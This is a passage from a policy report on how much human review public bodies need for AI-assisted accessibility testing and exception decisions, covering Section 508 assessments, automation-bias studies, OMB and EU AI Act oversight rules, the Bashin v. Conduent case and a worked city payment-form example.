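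This study is 16 years old. It used WCAG 2.0, and evaluators have since gained better guidance, such as the federal Trusted Tester method, so today's certified testers may not miss the same third of problems. But the study still matters for newer research on AI agents, which treats expert audits as the correct answer. If experts miss some real faults, a few of the agents' apparent false alarms are probably correct, as Mishra and colleagues suspected.

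Relying only on software was worse, at least with the tools of that period. Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013) compared six automated checkers in *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*. The checkers covered at most half of the success criteria and found 14 to 38 percent of the violations. Some of the tools that found more violations also raised more false alarms. Wanscher and colleagues still cite this study as evidence that relying only on automated checkers harms an evaluation. Its percentages no longer describe the best tools, since AI agents did far better in the 2026 studies.

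A sensible study today would compare an AI agent, an expert, and the two together on the same pages, and have disabled users judge which faults stop them from using the pages. The agent studies did not do this, so nobody yet knows how many of an agent's mistakes an accessibility expert would catch.

### What federal agencies test

Anyone arguing for human control also has to consider how well human-run institutions already perform. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* uses self-reported answers from 60 federal agencies and 152 of their components (subordinate bodies such as bureaus). Only the 60 agencies supplied the conformance figures, which were supposed to include their components.

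The report gives two easily confused percentages for each type of technology: the share of all items that agencies tested in the past year, and the share of those tested items that fully conformed. The last column shows their product, which estimates the share of all items that agencies had tested and found to fully conform.

| Type of technology | Share of all items tested | Share of tested items that fully conformed | Tested and conforming, as a share of all items |
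|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% | about 27% |
| Intranet pages | 53% | 65% | about 34% |
| Electronic documents | 25% | 38% | about 10% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% | about 3% |
| Software | 5% | 47% | about 2% |

Hardware has the best conformance rate, but agencies tested only about 4 percent of items. If they chose the newest machines or the ones they expected to pass, the other 96 percent could be much worse. GSA warns that agencies testing a narrow set of items often report higher conformance.

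The totals are also rough. Between 32 and 45 percent of agencies, depending on the type of technology, could not estimate how many items they had. The 30 agencies that reported on their intranets counted only 4,701 pages, an average of about 157 each, which seems far too few for the federal government. About half of agencies had no way to track their test results.

Only 37 percent of agencies' ten most-viewed public web pages fully conformed, compared with 72 percent of all the public pages they tested. Part of the gap may exist because GSA seems to have entered a zero for agencies that did not test. If it did so for the 12 agencies that tested none of their top public pages, the average among the other 48 would be about 46 percent, which is still low for such heavily used pages.

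Common faults on the top web pages included missing text alternatives, poor contrast and unnamed controls like the city's card-number field. Simple software can find many of these. For such faults, more automated checking would help, and human judgement about difficult criteria was not the main obstacle.

### Verification, exceptions and self-assessment

Agencies ask for accessibility more consistently than they check for it. In the GSA assessment, 48 percent of agencies almost always put accessibility requirements in their requests to vendors, but only 30 percent almost always verified what the vendor delivered. Half verified deliverables sometimes, rarely or never. Agencies also complained that vendors' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable, so many apparently accepted products despite distrusting the reports.

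Agencies did little to track the formal exceptions that an official must approve. About half had no process for tracking undue burden, fundamental alteration and "best meets" exceptions. About 67 percent did not create or maintain plans for alternative means of access. Some of those agencies may have had no exceptions to plan for, but eight agencies reported 979 current "best meets" exceptions, which require alternative means.

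Agencies with better procedures had better results more often, but not reliably. GSA rated 36 agencies as having stronger procedures for policy, purchasing and testing, and 16 of these (44 percent) also had higher conformance. Only 3 of the 24 agencies with weaker procedures did. Part of this link comes from the scoring, because an agency that did no testing got a low mark for its procedures and a zero for conformance.

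An agency's self-assessment can also overstate its performance. According to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*, the Social Security Administration was the only large agency rated "Very High" in all five categories, and the Department of Agriculture came close. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later examined the Department of Agriculture in detail in *Federal Accessibility*, published in November 2026. GAO found that the department only partially followed leading practices for testing and had an outdated policy with no accompanying manual. FedScoop reported that the policy was 12 years old.

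Officials' optimism extends beyond accessibility. MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on a different audit, compares auditors' risk ratings for 53 federal technology investments with those of the agencies' chief information officers. The two agreed on 27, while the auditors saw more risk in 24 and less in 2. Twenty-one of the officials' ratings were out of date, so a signed human judgement also needs checking and renewal.

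### The covert test

Between September 2025 and February 2026, GAO went undercover to report accessibility problems to 23 agencies and see how they would respond. Fourteen agencies, or 61 percent, fixed the problem. The nine that had not by May included the Social Security Administration, according to FedScoop.

Nineteen of the 23 agencies never replied, so at least 10 agencies must have fixed the problem without telling the person who reported it. A blind resident who reported a problem like this would have to keep trying the page to find out whether it worked.

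GAO cautions that a single report may not represent how an agency handles all its feedback, so the Social Security Administration's failure doesn't disprove its high rating. The test also did not involve AI or formal approvals. But it separates detecting a problem from fixing it, two steps that discussions of human oversight often combine. Although the auditors had already found the problem and agencies only had to read the message and repair the page, nearly four in ten did not do so.

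Lack of staff explains some of this. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, one of the nine, lost "all temporary and potentially permanent" accessibility staff in 2025, according to the GAO report that FedScoop quotes. Its officials thought the department was very likely developing technology without testing it, but they had no data on how much. The Department of Homeland Security did better in GAO's review, but it also had fewer accessibility staff, and some of its teams built technology outside the official process.

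People ran all of these processes, so human control does not guarantee accessible services. The record also does not show that software would decide better, because agencies mostly failed to test, verify and repair. GSA's *Recommendations* advises agencies to expand automated and manual testing, and to train staff to use AI tools to evaluate and repair content. An agency without testers that follows only the advice about AI will have more findings but no one to check them.

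### What makes review effective

Reviewers need enough time, but there is only weak evidence that more time alone reduces errors. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach et al., 2025) tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor and then saw advice from an AI system. In 7 percent of cases, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one because of bad advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

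How reviewers use their time may matter more. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people. Some had to stop and think before they could rely on the AI, for example by answering first themselves, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the AI's answer with an explanation. The finance director could write down which budgets matter before she opens the model's draft. That takes a few minutes and would make a missing grant easier to notice.

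The evidence for skill is stronger, and some of it comes from accessibility. Besides the gap between experts and non-experts on WCAG 2.0, a related study by Yesilada, Brajnik and Harper found that three experts could find all the problems on a page, while it took 14 non-experts. General training in AI did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, so a reviewer needs skill in the subject she reviews. Only 27 percent of agencies in the GSA assessment had mandatory Section 508 training, and GSA reports that 55 percent did not offer training tailored to people's roles.

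Reviewers may also lose skill by relying on the tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a later test, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show what happens to an experienced tester over years, but it is still a reason to have testers test some pages entirely by hand.

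Access to evidence helps when the reviewer can use it to check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze, but not when checking took as much effort as solving it. For a finding about the payment form, steps that a developer can repeat in a minute would help more than a fluent paragraph about why the form fails. Solving a maze is very different from assessing a budget, so this is moderate evidence at best for a decision about undue burden.

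Authority to refuse has the least experimental support, although review can correct little without it. Staff in Allegheny County had the authority to override wrong scores and used it. In the GSA assessment, about 70 percent of agencies had no deadlines for repairing faults, but 80 to 90 percent of those with deadlines usually met them. The deadlines may not be the cause, since agencies that set them may simply be better run.

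Having to answer for the result also seems to help. In an older laboratory study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions in a simulated flight task, and these students made fewer automation errors than the others. This supports naming the official who decides, but the students knew in advance that someone would question them, and an official who expects nobody to read her reasons has less cause to be careful.

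Rejecting a faulty form also requires someone who can fix it. In the survey of state technology officials reported by Farmington Voice, 69 percent of states lacked the resources or staff to address every accessibility problem on their websites and apps. In those states, a reviewer may correctly reject a form that still goes live because the deadline has arrived and the developers are busy.

Even officials with ample authority may choose not to use it. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought an electronic health record system in 2018 under a contract originally worth $10 billion. In a letter reported in FedScoop's *VA secretary*, Secretary Doug Collins acknowledged that the department knew at the time that the product did not fully comply with Section 508. A lawsuit filed in 2024 alleges that the contract required an accessible system but the department rolled this one out anyway. The department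 argued in court that the "best meets" and undue burden exceptions applied. In July 2025, Judge John Bates found that the department's written justification from 2017 did not show that either exception applied, and left the question for later in the case.

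## Which safeguards and accountability rules keep the decision answerable?

Judge Bates could test the Department of Veterans Affairs' reasons for buying an inaccessible system because someone had written them down in 2017. An official who excuses a city's payment form from accessibility requirements also relies on records that other people made, such as scan results, test notes, the vendor's replies and a cost estimate. An error in any of these can lead to a bad decision, even if the official reads them all carefully.

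### Testing the tool before using it

A faulty rule in a scanner produces the same wrong result on every page. Agencies can find such rules in advance with a method from the Revised 508 Standards Transition Workgroup's *Overview of Testing Methods for 508 Conformance* (2023). A tester writes short code samples with known correct results. For a rule about images, one sample has a picture with no text alternative and should fail, another has a picture with a suitable alternative and should pass, and a third has no picture, so the rule should not apply. The samples should cover as many ways of passing and failing as possible.

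The tester runs the rule on each sample, and senior accessibility experts compare the results with manual test results. If the rule gets a sample wrong, the agency turns it off or has a developer correct it. The agency then tries the remaining rules on several real websites, because short samples leave out much of what happens on a full page. It also lists the requirements that no rule covers, which testers must check by hand.

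A scanner's results also depend on its settings. According to the workgroup, scanners either raise many false alarms or, if the agency configures them to avoid false alarms, test only a small part of the standard. Some also report failures of criteria that Section 508 does not include. A city could have the opposite problem, because a setting labeled "Section 508" would test WCAG 2.0 and omit the 12 criteria that WCAG 2.1 added at Levels A and AA. One of these lets a browser recognize and fill in a card-number field, which helps people who find typing difficult.

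The workgroup designed this method for fixed rules, but a city could adapt it for an AI checker. Because a model's output may vary between runs on the same sample, the city could run each sample five times and count the errors. But running one sample five times reveals less than running five different samples once each, so the city should put most of its effort into writing more samples.

### Testing by hand and with disabled people

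The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies more general advice in memorandum M-24-08, *Strengthening Digital Accessibility and the Management of Section 508* (Young, 2023). The memorandum recommends regular scans of all web content, along with manual testing.

M-24-08 is probably still in force, though an agency should confirm this with OMB before relying on it. The memo has no expiry date. Some of it refers to a diversity order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but most of it is based on Section 508, which is still law. OMB's later memo on AI explicitly replaced an earlier AI memo, but not M-24-08.

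The memo recommends two resources for manual testing. The ICT Testing Baseline lists the minimum checks that a test of web content must include, but does not explain how to do them. The Trusted Tester process provides set steps that a trained person follows to inspect the code of each page. If two testers disagree about the payment form, they can compare their steps and see where they diverged. Both resources cover Section 508, so a city would have to add the 12 newer criteria itself.

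According to the memo, an agency that cannot test everything by hand should start with services that have heavy traffic, many complaints, poor results in user research or a lawsuit against them. A city would test its payment form long before its press releases from 2014.

Even a form that meets the standard can confuse residents, so the memo also recommends testing with disabled people before launch. The city could invite three disabled residents to pay a pretend bill with a test card. If one gives up at the phrase "service premises identifier", the city can reword it. Residents with other disabilities may still be unable to pay even if all three succeed.

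### Checking vendors, updates and complaints

M-24-08 encourages agencies to check a vendor's accessibility report before they buy and, when appropriate, again after the product changes. GSA advises agencies to define the test method in every technology contract, reject work that fails, and require repair or replacement at the vendor's expense. If a contract does not define the method, a vendor can argue that it promised only a scan with no errors.

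GSA's testing guidance, *Play 10*, lists four levels of testing: an automated scan, a spot check, a test of one component and a comprehensive test. It suggests choosing among them by risk, so not every update needs a full test. A new footer on the city's website might need only a scan, but a new card payment page would justify testing the whole payment process again.

Most of M-24-08 consists of recommendations, but it requires each agency to publish the name and email address of its Section 508 program manager, a way to report problems, and instructions for filing a formal complaint. These requirements had been in place for well over a year when most agencies failed to reply to GAO's undercover auditors.

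Cities have a similar duty under the older ADA regulations, which require a public body with 50 or more employees to designate an ADA coordinator and publish a grievance procedure. When someone complains about the payment form, the coordinator needs to be able either to get a developer to repair it or to take the complaint to the official who excused it.

The memo also requires agencies to report on their compliance every year, but 43 agencies did not respond to the 2025 assessment. Section 508 may not cover some of them, since GSA has asked Congress to clarify which agencies the law binds.

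### Which AI tools count as high-impact?

OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also still seems to be in force. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. A tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, employment or access to critical government services. Having a person approve the output does not by itself take a tool out of this category.

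By April 3, 2026, agencies had to meet seven minimum requirements for such tools:

- test the tool before use
- assess its likely impact
- monitor its performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

If a tool does not meet the required safeguards, the agency must stop using it. The impact assessment needs comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the tool, and a signature from the person accepting the risk. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by giving it sample cases and examining the answers.

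M-25-21 does not explain what makes oversight suitable, so an agency could formally comply by assigning one hurried reviewer. Research on reviewers gives little reason to expect that to work. The agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must renew waivers every year, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, temporary pilots that meet certain conditions are also exempt. The memo binds federal agencies but not cities, and it gives the public no enforceable rights.

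A checker that only applies fixed rules is not AI under the memo, regardless of how many pages it scans. An AI agent that tests web pages would rarely be high-impact AI if trained testers confirm its findings before anyone acts on them.

A tool that drafts accessibility exceptions is harder to classify. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for determining terms of federal employment, including reasonable accommodation for a disabled employee. Excusing software from an accessibility standard is a different decision from refusing an accommodation, but it could have much the same effect on a blind inspector at the food inspection agency, who might not be able to do her job without help.

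How the official uses the draft also matters. If the tool only fills in the product's name and adds up costs, its output is probably not a principal basis for the decision. If the official has signed all 40 of its recommendations unchanged, the agency would struggle to claim that the drafts were only background, though the official may have left them unchanged because they were good. Agencies handle few exceptions of this kind, so treating the tool as high-impact from the start would add little work and avoid a dispute over whether its output was a principal basis.

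### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about human oversight than M-25-21. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which M-25-21 does not mention. The Act also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

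These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, shortly before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

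Older systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at August 2, 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still lists these systems separately after the amendment.

Even after these dates, Article 14 would probably not cover most of the tools discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, but not testing web pages or comparing a town's budget with the cost of a repair.

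| Tool | M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Article 14 (EU, from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner with fixed rules | Not AI | Does not apply |
| AI agent that tests web pages | Usually not high-impact if testers confirm its findings | Probably does not apply |
| AI model that drafts an accessibility exception | High-impact if the draft is a principal basis for the decision | Probably does not apply if the model assesses only the public body's burden |
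| AI model that judges a person's eligibility for public benefits | Presumed high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision | Generally applies |

Article 14 is also mainly a rule about design. It requires that people be able to override a system, but for most uses it does not require anyone to check each result, so a town could comply fully even if its employee never overrides anything.

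### Who answers for a failure?

The city answers to residents for the payment form even though a vendor supplied it, but it can try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract. The FTC may also take action against a vendor that advertises more than it can prove, as it did against accessiBe.

A contractor also risks liability under false claims laws when it certifies to a government that its work meets the contract and asks for payment. The federal government and many states have these laws, which penalize anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money. Under California's law, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered.

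### Bashin v. Conduent

Bryan Bashin is a blind man who camps in California's state parks several times a year. In August 2017, the parks department opened a new reservation website, ReserveCalifornia.com, and he found he could not use it with his screen reader. Conduent had built the site under a contract worth more than $66 million, which it took over from a Xerox company. The contract required the site to meet WCAG 2.0 Level AA. According to Relman Colfax, one of the two law firms that represented him, Bashin gave state officials his evidence, and they left it to him to sue.

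His allegations are in TRE Legal Practice's *Second Amended Complaint for Violations of the California False Claims Act*. While bidding, the company presented reports from two automated checkers, AChecker and WAVE, that showed no errors. It suggested that these reports were enough to demonstrate compliance. In March 2017, the department asked why the planned tests of the site's functions did not include an accessibility checker. The project manager replied that the company would run the automated test again once the features were final, and the department accepted this.

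The finished website allegedly had pages without titles or headings, unlabeled controls and other basic faults. The company requested payment at least 16 times by the end of 2018, and the state paid at least $10 million. According to the complaint, the company certified with each request, explicitly or implicitly, that the work met the contract. The department allegedly lacked the expertise to judge the testing and relied on the company's assurances.

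Conduent offered a telephone line, but it was open only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The most popular campsites became available at 8 a.m., six months ahead, and often went quickly. The friend who sometimes helped Bashin with the website was free only after 6:30 p.m. on weekdays, so he often missed the campsites he wanted.

In November 2019, Judge Brad Seligman of Alameda County Superior Court let the case go ahead (*Demurrer to Complaint Overruled*, 2019). He found the false claims allegations specific enough and let Bashin sue the contractor, Conduent, for interfering with his right to use a public service. Conduent cited a Florida case in which a town had given a man the information he wanted on a thumb drive. The judge found that case different because Bashin had said why the telephone line was not equivalent. He ruled before any evidence was presented, so he did not decide whether Conduent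 had lied. The ruling does not bind other courts.

The parties settled in 2023 for $2.05 million, and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release of Claims* (2023), $1.75 million covered Bashin's civil rights claims and his lawyers' fees. Another $250,000 settled the false claims part, with $162,500 going to the state and $87,500 to Bashin. The last $50,000 paid for an accessibility audit by an outside firm. The parks department directed the audit, and US eDirect, Conduent's subcontractor, had to address the audit's findings.

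The state's share was about 1.6 percent of the $10 million it had paid by the end of 2018. The contract allowed the department to charge up to $10,000 for each day the website failed a mandatory requirement. At that rate, the charges would have reached about $7 million by July 2019, nearly two years after launch. The settlement left the department's rights under the contract unchanged, but a buyer who tests the product before accepting it does not have to recover the money afterwards.

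A lawsuit is a slow safeguard. More than six years passed between the launch and the court's approval of the settlement, and the independent audit began only after that. A tester with a screen reader could probably have found the missing titles and unlabeled controls in an afternoon.

### The payment form from scan to signature

Suppose the city with the water bill form starts testing the form's three pages in January 2027, about three months before its Title II deadline. A scanner and an AI agent report 14 possible failures. A trained tester tries to reproduce each one, confirms 9, rejects 5 as false alarms, and finds 2 that the software missed.

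These 11 faults include the unnamed card-number field and an expiry-date menu that traps keyboard users. Another appears only when the bank rejects a card, which the screen reader does not announce. When the city tests the form with three disabled residents, one hears no error and believes she has paid. Outside the test, she might find out only when she was charged a late fee.

The vendor agrees to repair ten faults within three weeks, as its contract requires. It claims the silent rejection comes from the city's old billing system, which the vendor can replace for $2.4 million. Since the vendor would profit from the replacement, the city asks an independent developer to check. The developer agrees about the cause but suggests a $6,000 change that would email residents within a minute of a failed payment.

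City staff then ask an AI model to draft a determination. The draft recommends excusing the fault as an undue burden because $2.4 million is 12 times the web team's annual budget of $200,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the model used the wrong budget.

| Step | What the city keeps on file | What software may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Date, version of the form, version of the tool or model, results, and criteria it did not test | Run the checks and describe possible failures | Choose the standard and confirm that someone has validated the tool |
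| Manual test | Steps to repeat each fault, and reasons for rejecting false alarms | Organize notes and suggest repairs | Confirm or reject each finding and test what the software cannot |
| Test with residents | What each person tried and where they got stuck | Transcribe notes, with consent | Watch, ask questions and judge the effect |
| Vendor's reply | Promised repairs, quotes and the second opinion | Compare the reply with the contract | Check the vendor's claims and retest its repairs |
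| Draft | The prompt, the model's draft and the source of every figure | Gather figures, list options and write the draft | Correct errors and add missing facts |
| Determination | Signed reasons, limits, alternative means and end date | Format the final text and send reminders | Weigh the resources, decide and sign |

The city manager has formally designated the finance director to decide. She needs to read the finding about rejected cards, the resident's account, both technical opinions, the quote and the list of available money, but not the 14 raw reports. Before opening the model's draft, she writes down which budgets she thinks count.

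The water department takes in $30 million a year, so the new system would cost 8 percent of that. Most of the money is committed to treatment plants and pipes, but $1.5 million in reserves is not. The draft also omits a $40,000 grant. Even with the reserves and the grant, the city would be $860,000 short. She asks whether the department could postpone other work, and learns that the only large project is replacing a water main that has burst twice.

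She decides that replacing the billing system this year would be an undue burden. The exception covers only the silent rejection, so the ten other repairs go ahead. The exception ends in June 2028, when the billing contract expires and the city can require a conforming system. Until then, the city will send the emails, waive late fees after rejected payments and extend its telephone hours into the evening.

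Another official might reasonably refuse the exception, perhaps because the city could borrow the money, but the resident or a court could see which figures the director used, what she would have had to give up and why she thought that was too much. If the file contained only the model's draft and her signature, they would see a comparison with the web team's budget and no sign that anyone had questioned it.

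The director, or whoever holds her power by then, should reopen the decision before June 2028 if the vendor changes the card page, a cheaper repair appears, or the city receives new money. She should also reopen it if a resident reports that the emails arrive too late or do not work with her screen reader, or if the evidence proves wrong, for example because the quote included work the city did not need. Software can detect new versions of the form and send reminders, and the accessibility coordinator can pass on complaints, but the director or her successor must decide whether the exception still stands.

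### When a lighter process is enough

If the testers, developers, lawyers and finance director spend a combined six working days on this work, at $80 an hour, it will cost about $3,840, plus payments to the residents who took part. It might take six weeks, mostly spent waiting for the vendor. That is reasonable for a decision about $2.4 million and access to an essential service, but it would be far too much for the unnamed card-number field.

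The city only needs to repair and retest most faults. Repairing a doubtful fault may even be cheaper than finding out whether it is real, as long as the repair cannot break something else. A page of local news might need a scan and an occasional spot check. A short review could be enough to renew an exception if nothing has changed, provided someone asks the affected residents whether the alternative works.

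GSA has suggested that Congress consider oversight methods from cybersecurity, such as requiring an authorization before a system can operate. An official could then stop an inaccessible system before it launches. The requirement could also create long queues, as the older FedRAMP process did for cloud services. A sensible version would require the official's approval only for major systems and exceptions, and let trained staff approve routine updates.

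Delay can also harm the people the process is supposed to protect. If a water main breaks and residents have to boil their water, the city should publish a notice immediately as plain text, which screen readers handle well, and have someone check the page the same day.
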